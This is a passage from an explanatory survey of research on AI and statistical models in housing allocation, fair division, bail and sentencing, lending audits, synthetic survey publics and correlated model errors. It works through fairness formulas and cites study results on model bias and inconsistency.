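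Neither benchmark is a reliable guide to who should be housed. Other researchers have criticised the VI-SPDAT for bias against some groups and for oversimplifying complex needs. Caseworkers sometimes favour less vulnerable households, and earlier work by three of the same researchers found that these households can gain more from intensive support. The strongest evidence against using these two models is therefore that they are inconsistent between runs, which would be a fault under any theory of who deserves housing.

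The result applies to two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were small even in 2025. An agency with the same confidentiality rules could now run much stronger open models on its own computers. It would still need to repeat the ranking and compare the two lists before using either.

### Dividing goods between several people

A kidney or a housing place goes to one person or household. In other problems, such as dividing an inheritance, everyone gets something and the question is whether the shares are fair. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, asked models to play a pirate and judge whether their share of a treasure was acceptable. In one example, the ten items are worth $236 in total to the model's pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73, while three other pirates divide the rest.

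Economists have several formal standards for this. An allocation is proportional if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, as that person judges it:

v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M) / n

Here v_i is the value that person i places on a set of items, A_i is that person's share and M is the whole treasure. A quarter of $236 is $59, so a share worth $73 passes. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share:

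v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_h) for every other person h

When items can't be split, envy-freeness is sometimes impossible, so there are weaker standards. One allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would eliminate it. Suppose a pirate values their own share at $60 and a neighbour's at $80, including a necklace worth $25. Without the necklace, the neighbour's share would be worth $55 to the pirate, so the allocation meets the weaker standard.

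Han and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of 150 people who had judged the same allocations under the same conditions. The models agreed with individual people in 55% to 67% of cases. Random guessing would give about 50%. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, had the highest agreement, ahead of the newest and most capable models. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 61%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest agreement.

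Models agreed most with people when the share was very small or very large, which is also where people agreed most with each other. In the kidney results, too, models matched people on clear cases and differed from them on contested ones. The models usually accepted envy-free shares but accepted far fewer of those that met only the weaker standards, which people were more willing to accept.

Some questions let the model swap shares with another pirate. Models were much more likely than people to accept swaps that left nobody worse off. Unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else but left the model worse off. A model that chooses equal treatment for two kidney patients may therefore still favor itself when its own share is at stake, although the two studies tested mostly different models.

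An earlier study by Hosseini and Khanna, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had models act as the person dividing the goods. According to Pokharel and colleagues, it found that models could sometimes satisfy one standard of fairness, but that their choices often differed from people's and changed with the wording of the prompt. So models also differ from people outside medicine, and when dividing goods rather than judging their own share.

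Fine-tuning had the same weakness here as with kidneys. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B on people's judgements, the models improved unevenly, largely by giving the most common human answer more often, and did not reproduce the disagreement among people. The researchers think existing collections of human fairness judgements are too small to teach a model more than that.

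## Judging individuals in courts and lending

Judges detain some defendants before trial, and banks refuse some applicants, because of what those people might do. A judge could release every defendant, and a bank could lend to far more people than it does, whereas a homelessness service turns households away because it has too few places.

The two decisions have the same structure. The judge or the bank estimates the probability p that the person will reoffend or default, then acts on the estimate. Where to draw the line depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing someone who reoffends is c times as bad as detaining someone who would not have, detention does less expected harm only when

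p > 1 / (1 + c)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of this relative cost from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the line from 28% down to 6%. For a bank that earns £1,000 from a repaid loan and loses £9,000 on a default, the line is at 10%. The bank can also charge a risky borrower more interest instead of refusing the loan, much as a judge can set higher bail.

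### Scoring tools and language models

Two kinds of software produce such estimates. A statistical scoring tool combines a fixed list of facts about a person, usually with a formula based on what earlier defendants or borrowers did. The same facts always give the same score. A language model works from a written description of the case, and little of its training data records who reoffended or repaid. It can take account of details that don't fit on a form, but its answers are less stable. Findings about one kind are therefore weak evidence about the other.

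AI and statistical models can also be used together. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) describes using AI to turn exchanges between people in a low-security correctional facility into measurements for a statistical model, and reports that these measurements could predict reoffending well. But in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a language model's own predictions explained nothing about who reoffended beyond what the court data already did, and the court data explained little.

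### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a scoring tool from the company Northpointe, dates from the 1990s. It uses 137 questions. One is whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. The tool scores the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

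In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores with its arrest records for the two years after each person was scored. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |
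| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

The same data support both the claim that COMPAS was biased and the claim that it was fair. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that it was fair because a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

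Chouldechova derived a formula that explains how this can happen. Suppose that a share p of a group reoffends, which is the group's base rate. The tool misses a share of these people, the false-negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of the group that does not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate:

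FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 40%. In the group with a base rate of 25%, the tool flags 150 of the 250 who reoffend and 100 of the 750 who don't, so the false-positive rate is about 13%.

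Equalising the false-positive rates would create a different inequality. To lower the first group's rate to 13% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 80% of the people in that group who go on to reoffend. If both groups instead had a false-positive rate of 25% and a false-negative rate of 40%, 71% of the people flagged in the first group would reoffend, compared with 44% in the second. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

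A judge reading a score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend, but a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, the share of such defendants who are flagged as risky. Chouldechova shows that if every flagged defendant receives the same extra penalty, the average extra penalty for those who would not reoffend differs between groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If a medium or high score in Broward County added 100 days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about 21 more days in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If the score instead brought a place on a support programme, these Black defendants would receive that help more often than their white counterparts.

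Agreement with human decisions can't show which kind of fairness to choose. The formula applies to judges' yes-or-no predictions as well as a tool's, so judges face the same conflict. A model that copied a court's decisions exactly would also copy its error rates, and the match would not be evidence that those rates were fair.

The base rates may also be inaccurate. They count offences that led to a jail booking, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's rate will be too high. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica assembled its data. Correcting it lowered the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which affects the predictive values but barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates central to ProPublica's complaint.

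### Lay predictions

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether the court software COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They showed each of 400 online workers short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County and asked who would reoffend within two years. Individual workers were right 62% of the time. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the workers' pooled answers were right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well.

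The crowd and COMPAS made the same prediction for 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Together with the two accuracy figures, this implies that both were right about roughly 51% of defendants and both wrong about 18%, which means they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they agreed. Both also showed significant racial disparities, so matching the lay predictions would not have made COMPAS fair.

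Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) point out in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that the experiment was unusually favourable to people. Participants saw only five relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Lin and colleagues replicated the original result, then had people predict violent reoffending, which has a base rate of 11%. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Predicting that nobody would reoffend violently would also have been right 89% of the time, so people's main error was greatly overestimating the risk.

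When given more information, people also ranked defendants' risk less accurately than an established scoring tool did. In a dataset where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, while the half that the tool scored as riskiest contained 74%.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Testing accuracy requires knowing what people did, but judges' and lenders' decisions hide some of the outcomes. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) notes that defendants in detention cannot commit pretrial misconduct, so nobody learns what they would have done if released. A bank likewise never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

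Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released (15%) miss their court date. If the court had released everyone, the share missing court could have been anything from 10.5% (if none of the other 300 did) to 40.5% (if all of them did). Using released defendants to estimate how detained defendants with similar records would have behaved narrows this range only if the judge had no other reason for treating the two groups differently. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the file does not record.

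Differences between judges can provide some of the missing outcomes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research in which some judges were consistently stricter than others in comparable bail cases. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, the people a lenient judge releases will include some whom a strict judge would have detained, and researchers can see what they do after release. No judge releases everyone, though, so the outcomes for the riskiest cases remain unknown. A lender could get similar evidence by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

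The best-known comparison with real judges is a 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes it as showing that a statistical model using the information available at bail hearings could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime, although New York law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee.

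*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a model trained to predict judges' decisions that did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it applied their usual standards more consistently. But not every tool outperforms judges. The review also describes a 2025 study in which a pretrial scoring tool made more errors than judges and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail.

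### Models and judges on the same cases

Language models can also decide the legal question itself. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The case was an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In half the versions, the defendant regretted the conflict and later worked for reconciliation; in the other half, he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Participants also read an earlier decision that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. That decision was legally relevant but not binding, and the researchers considered the defendant's character irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

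The largest difference came when precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, as did about 91% of students but only 40% of judges. Across the four versions, precedent significantly affected the decisions of GPT-4o and the students, but sympathy did not. The reverse was true for the judges. However, only about eight judges saw each version, and they had an hour to read a long case.

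Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and should influence it too, it acknowledged the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they asked it to reason as a legal realist, who expects judges to weigh justice and policy as well as formal rules, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. Sympathy made a difference only when GPT-4o played a legal scholar reviewing the trial court. Posner and Saran say this brought it closer to the judges, but the effect they report ran in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o endorsing the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

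Asking GPT-4o for a prediction instead of a decision did not help either. It predicted that 17 or 18 of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, whichever version it read. Newer models may be better at such forecasts, but Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found that the usual measures overstated how well four of them did. Their paper, *Predicting the Court*, tested the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a full term of US Supreme Court cases.

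When Posner and Saran reran the war crimes case in 14 configurations, mostly of newer models, 12 gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still far from them. Its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60. For the original GPT-4o, the differences were 11 and 21 points. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of its two temperature settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting.

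Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues about the defendant's character because it was given only summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), a follow-up, used a more ordinary case. It had GPT-5 decide which state's law applied to a car accident, a question other researchers had put to 61 federal judges. The injured passenger's damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law, as the case described it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap.

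In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the others, it was in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. The table shows how often each decision-maker chose the answer the researchers considered correct.

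| | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same, but for different reasons. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, which suggests that it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court. The judges tended to avoid the cap, applying it in 31% of cases, although the researchers' reading of the law required it in 46%. This shortfall was about twice as large under South Dakota's standard as under Wyoming's rule. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time, so the war crimes result may not apply to judges in general.

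Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate decisions. Under the legal commentary that South Dakota courts follow, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and Posner and Saran doubt that this was wrong. For these cases, GPT-5's perfect score may show only that it agreed with the people who designed the experiment. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for judgement, yet when the accident happened in Kansas and the injured passenger was sympathetic, only about a third of the judges applied the cap.

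In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it, because few people think students would make better judges than professionals. This argument is weak, since students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. Their stronger argument is that judges sometimes depart from a rule in different ways to avoid an absurd or unjust result, and that a court system relying on one model would lose this variety. How much this matters depends on whether people want judges to have such discretion, which we can't learn by comparing decisions.

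When the law leaves a choice open, AI models can disagree almost completely. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five AI systems would advise a company to break a contract when it had a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended this every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. A firm that changed its AI supplier could get the opposite advice on the same facts.

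### Matched loan applications

An auditor can test a lender's model for unequal treatment without knowing who would have repaid, by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the decision changes. Early audits of language models stated the applicant's race. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real records, varied race and credit score, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. It also cites work by Cook and Kazinnik in which the gaps were larger than those seen historically.

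Agarwal and colleagues changed the applicant's neighbourhood and left out the applicant's race. They used 8,373 real loan applications that US lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models judged each application twice, once with the real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances and the loan stayed the same. The prompt included the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents.

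The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model refused the version with the real neighbourhood. The figures are averages over 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

| | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
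| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white neighbourhood. No instruction reduced the gap in every model, and a general request to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 percentage points.

Mistral's decisions look almost fair by this measure, but its reasons for refusal do not. When it refused both versions of an application for a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases with the real neighbourhood and 7.7% with the white one. That reason gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. The finance-trained version of Llama cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the applications contained no credit history. The general fairness request increased the number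 of significant gaps in the use of "Other" from 20 to 35, out of 60 combinations of model, state and group.

These results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might behave differently. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with complete applications. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models were not trained on, which could have weakened the fairness instructions. A lender could remove the percentage of minority residents from the prompt, although an address might convey much the same information. The models did not set interest rates, so the audit would miss a model that approved both versions of an application but set a higher rate for one.

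Lenders had refused all of these applications, so every refusal by a model matched the lender's decision. In the New York example, Llama 3.1 agreed with lenders more often when it was given the real neighbourhood (54.7%) than when it was given the white one (34.0%). A test that scored models on agreement with lenders would have counted the extra refusals as better performance. None of the applicants got the loan they applied for, so there are no repayment records to show which refusals were mistakes.

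## Models used in place of the public

A council that wants to charge every household a flood levy needs to know what residents think, but a proper survey takes time and money. Some organisations now ask a language model to answer as residents would. Model answers used in place of a survey form a synthetic public.

### How a synthetic public is made

Researchers usually turn each record from a survey or census into a short description of a person, called a persona, such as a 52-year-old woman who rents her home and votes for the centre-left. They tell the model to answer the questionnaire as that person, repeat this for hundreds or thousands of personas, and pool the answers. In *Tastes without distinction* (2026), three models produced 554,940 responses this way, several for each person in the original survey. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls this approach emulation and distinguishes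 it from estimation, in which the model directly predicts what share of a population would choose each answer.

The idea became popular through a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), its answers correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.94. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions models reflect. Key's *It's kind of like magic* (2026) summarises their results: the models' opinions did not match those of the US population, and training on human feedback moved them towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model represented some groups poorly, including Mormons and widows.

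Synthetic publics are now in commercial and political use. Key describes a March 2026 Axios article which reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The article did not at first disclose that this finding came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru. According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), synthetic publics appeal to governments because they are quick and cheap, and can be questioned again after every change to a proposal. Key adds that they offer secrecy, since a minister could test a budget measure without leaking it.

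### Real choices from Chile, France and Brazil

A direct way to test whether models can stand in for the public is to give them choices that real people have already made. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used records from online platforms where volunteers repeatedly chose between two policy proposals. The records covered 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil, with 20 choices from each person. The researchers gave the models each person's age (or age band), sex and position on a numbered left-right scale, then had them choose between the same two proposals in the same language. They tested nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families on the Chilean data, each at three temperatures, and one model from each family on the French and Brazilian data.

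In Chile, the models picked the person's actual choice 51.0% to 57.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. No method could reach 100%, because people's answers depend partly on chance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that, in survey theory, an answer depends on whichever considerations come to mind at that moment. But simple methods did better than the models. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used each Chilean's first 18 choices to work out which proposals were popular, then predicted the last two. Always picking the more popular proposal was right 67.9% of the time, and adding personal characteristics raised this to 68.7%. On the same choices, the three models in the follow-up tests were right between 53.0% and 61.4% of the time. The popularity method had the advantage of human data on these proposals, which the models lacked. A council without such data could not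 use this method, but it also could not tell that its synthetic public was less accurate.

Agreement was higher in France (65.1% to 68.7%) and Brazil (57.2% to 63.6%). The proposals differed between countries, so these figures don't show that models represent French voters better than Chilean ones.

To measure how much people differ from each other, the researchers fitted a map on which every person and every proposal is a point, placed so that the positions predict the choices. They fitted a second map to the model's answers and lined the two up using the proposals. The synthetic people were much closer together than the real ones. The variance of their positions was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human level in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. Because variance is a squared measure, the typical synthetic person is about a third as far from the centre as the typical real one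 at 10.5% (√0.105 ≈ 0.32), and about 6% as far at 0.4%. The synthetic spread was smaller in all 270 repeated fits, so the result did not depend on the random starting point of the fitting software.

The thin personas must account for some of this. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position, and at a temperature of zero a model gives two identical personas the same answer to the same question. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of thin personas from the models' own tendency to give uniform answers. Richer personas might help, but a census can record people's age and housing more easily than the experiences that lead neighbours to disagree.

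Swapping the order of the two proposals also had a large effect, changing 12.3% to 31.2% of the models' choices, depending on the model, country and prompt.

### Why a left-right divide is not a population

Qwen3-32B's synthetic Chileans were more sharply divided by politics than real Chileans. Using their choices and basic personal details, a classifier could tell left from right 92.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% when it used real people's choices. Yet Qwen3-32B matched individual Chileans' choices only 52.3% of the time. When the personas left out political position, the classifier did no better than always guessing the larger group, so the left-right difference had come only from the prompt.

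Suppose the flood town has 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing residents, and that 30 of the first group and 20 of the second support the levy. In the synthetic survey, all 50 on the left support it and all 50 on the right oppose it. Support is 50% in both surveys, and higher on the left in both. But the synthetic survey omits the 20 left-wing opponents and the 20 right-wing supporters. A council looking for a compromise, or for reasons other than party loyalty, would most want to hear from those 40 residents.

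Even the divide between left and right in the model's choices depended on one line of the prompt. The original personas gave a political position as a bare number, such as 3 out of 10, without saying which end was the left. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia then labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right" and ran Qwen3-32B again. This changed 28.1% of its choices in Chile, 20.5% in France and 22.4% in Brazil. They also measured how strongly each proposal divided left from right, both in the model's choices and in people's, and correlated the two. With the proposals in their original order, the labels raised that correlation from −0.44 to 0.41 in Chile, from 0.49 to 0.83 in France and from 0.41 to 0.77 in Brazil. Before the change, the model's left-wing Chilean personas had tended to favour the right's proposals, and its right-wing personas the left's.

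The labels raised agreement with individuals by only 3 to 4 percentage points. In France and Brazil, agreement rose by 12 to 13 points with the proposals in one order and fell by about 6 points in the other. The published French and Brazilian files always list the proposal that the person chose first, so a model that favours the first option will seem to agree with people unless the order is reversed. The labels also failed to restore the missing variety. In Chile, the spread fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human level, and the division between left and right became about 2.7 times as strong as among real people.

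### Larger and survey-trained models

The largest model in that study had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are likely to have. Newer and stronger models do better at predicting totals. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

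r = V / G

Here G is the model's average squared error, and V is the average variance of a single person's answer. The study tested 16 models on 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after all the models' training had ended. The models were as accurate as polls of between 7 and 49 people, depending on the model. A poll of 49 people is typically off by about 7 percentage points on a question that splits the public 60/40, so the best model is useful for a first impression but can't be used to tell a narrow majority from a narrow minority.

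On 961 older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the public's answers as accurately as a survey of 23 respondents would. The open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, were equivalent to 6 to 8 respondents, and assuming that every answer is equally popular was equivalent to 4. On survey collections that cover populations with less presence online, such as Afrobarometer, the best model was equivalent to only 13 to 17 respondents. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of its total squared error. Simulating a panel of 16 personas was not consistently more accurate than asking for the percentages directly.

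These figures measure only the total for each question. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, checked whether synthetic people resemble real ones across 100 questions at once. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar synthetic person and found the distance that 95% of real people fall within. They then divided it by the same distance calculated between real people. A second sample of real people scores 1.00, and higher scores mean a worse match. The six models in the main test scored 1.20 to 1.28 on one US survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on another.

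A crude statistical method that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, so that one person's answers need not fit together, scored 1.16 and 1.25. The stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better than that method on one survey, but neither beat a statistical method that also used the links between pairs of questions. Both statistical methods used the real answers, which the models did not have, so they show what a good synthetic sample would look like more than what a council could build without a survey. Generating more synthetic people helped little. With 10,000 for every 100 real people, the three models tested still scored 1.09 to 1.13.

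Training a model on survey data can improve its accuracy without restoring variety to its answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a version of Tulu 3 70B trained on the World Values Survey answered one question correctly for 79.0% of respondents, compared with 18.5% for Qwen 3.5 9B, which did not have that training. But the Tulu model's answers to that question did not vary at all. GPT-4o, also without the training, had the same score and the same lack of variation. A model that gives everyone the majority's answer would produce this result.

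### When every agency asks the same model

Models give a narrow range of answers, as they also did when estimating extinction risk, and this matters more when many institutions rely on them. If ten agencies each make the wrong decision in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all ten will be wrong about the same case once in ten billion cases (0.1¹⁰). If all ten use one model and copy its errors, they will all be wrong in one case in ten. The average number of errors is the same, but when the agencies share a model, a person whom one wrongly turns away will be turned away by the other nine too.

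Complete copying is the extreme case. A simple formula covers the range in between, by assuming that some cases are more error-prone than others. If each agency errs with probability p and any two agencies' errors have a correlation of r, then

P(all n err) = ∏ (pk + i) / (k + i), for i from 0 to n − 1, where k = (1 − r)/r

If each of ten agencies has a 10% chance of error and the correlation between their errors is only 0.2, all ten are wrong together in about one in 2,600 cases. If the correlation is 0.68, this happens in about one in 29.

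*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the errors of separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, ten copies give about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy.

Buying models from different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models and found that when two were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter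 of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them may have been unsuitable. That share would be 75% if all the firms used the same model, and about 0.3% if they ranked applicants at random.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much such agreement shows about the models. Even two models with nothing in common will both fail on hard questions. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so their method can't distinguish a blind spot shared by all the models from a hard question. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right. The explanation makes no difference to a person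 refused by ten agencies, but it affects the remedy, because a human reviewer is more likely to catch a blind spot peculiar to models than an error on a case that is hard for everyone.

There is strong evidence that models share errors about public opinion. If the 16 models in Bang and colleagues' study had made unrelated errors, together they would have been as informative as 207 respondents on the older questions. In fact, they were as informative as 25, while the best model alone was as informative as 23. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. An agency that checks one model's synthetic public against another's will therefore often see agreement when both are wrong. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) compared six models with survey results from 12 countries and attributed 58% of the variation in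 their errors to errors that all six shared.

### Correcting the model with a smaller human sample

A council can measure such errors if it also surveys some real residents. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

The first term is the average of the model's predictions f for a large group of N people whose characteristics X are known but whose opinions are not. The second is the average difference between the real answers Y and the model's predictions among the n people surveyed. Suppose the model predicts 70% support for the levy across all 20,000 adults in the town. For the 400 residents in the survey it predicts 72%, but only 60% say yes. The model's prediction for those surveyed is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the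 town is 58%.

The correction works however biased the model is, provided that the survey and the large file represent the same population. It won't compensate for people who refuse to take part. The benefit depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain:

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 − R²)

If a model's predictions explain 10% of the variation in people's answers (an R² of 0.10), adding them to 1,000 interviews gives about as much information as 1,110 interviews. Wei and Zhu measured this gain on 83 questions from two large US surveys. Statistical models trained on earlier survey answers increased the effective sample by about 7% to 12%. The best language models added less than 3%, or fewer than 30 interviews per 1,000. Language models compared better with statistical models on new questions, where there are few earlier answers to train on. In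 predicting how people rate their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

The gains can be much larger for small groups. Bang and colleagues asked models to predict the views of 20 groups, such as younger voters or members of one party. Claude Fable 5.2's unaided predictions were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, they were as accurate as a survey of 163. Using that overall result as the prediction for every group was only as accurate as a survey of 15. The model predicts how far a group differs from the population better than it predicts the population's overall views. Zerhoudi's results fit this, because about two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country and cancels out when two countries are compared. Measuring that error in seven countries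 and subtracting it from the predictions for five others cut the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Bang and colleagues' results come from polls by a single US pollster around an election, so a town would need to test the approach on its own past surveys.

Human interviews also improve estimates more on some questions than on others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that if every question matters equally and costs the same to ask, the number of people asked each question should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after using the model's answers. A question with four times as much remaining variance should go to twice as many people. They trained a system on past surveys to predict which questions would have more remaining variance. In both of their tests, the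 method reduced squared error by about 11% compared with a survey of people alone that divided its interviews evenly between questions. Most of the gain came from moving interviews between questions. For 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in the other, the best weight to give the model's answers was zero.

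## What AI advice does to the person deciding

A model's judgement about risks or priorities usually goes to a person who can accept, change or ignore it. Suppose the flood town's planning officer asks a model whether the wall or the clinic should come first, and then writes her own recommendation to the council. Her recommendation depends on how she uses the model's answer.

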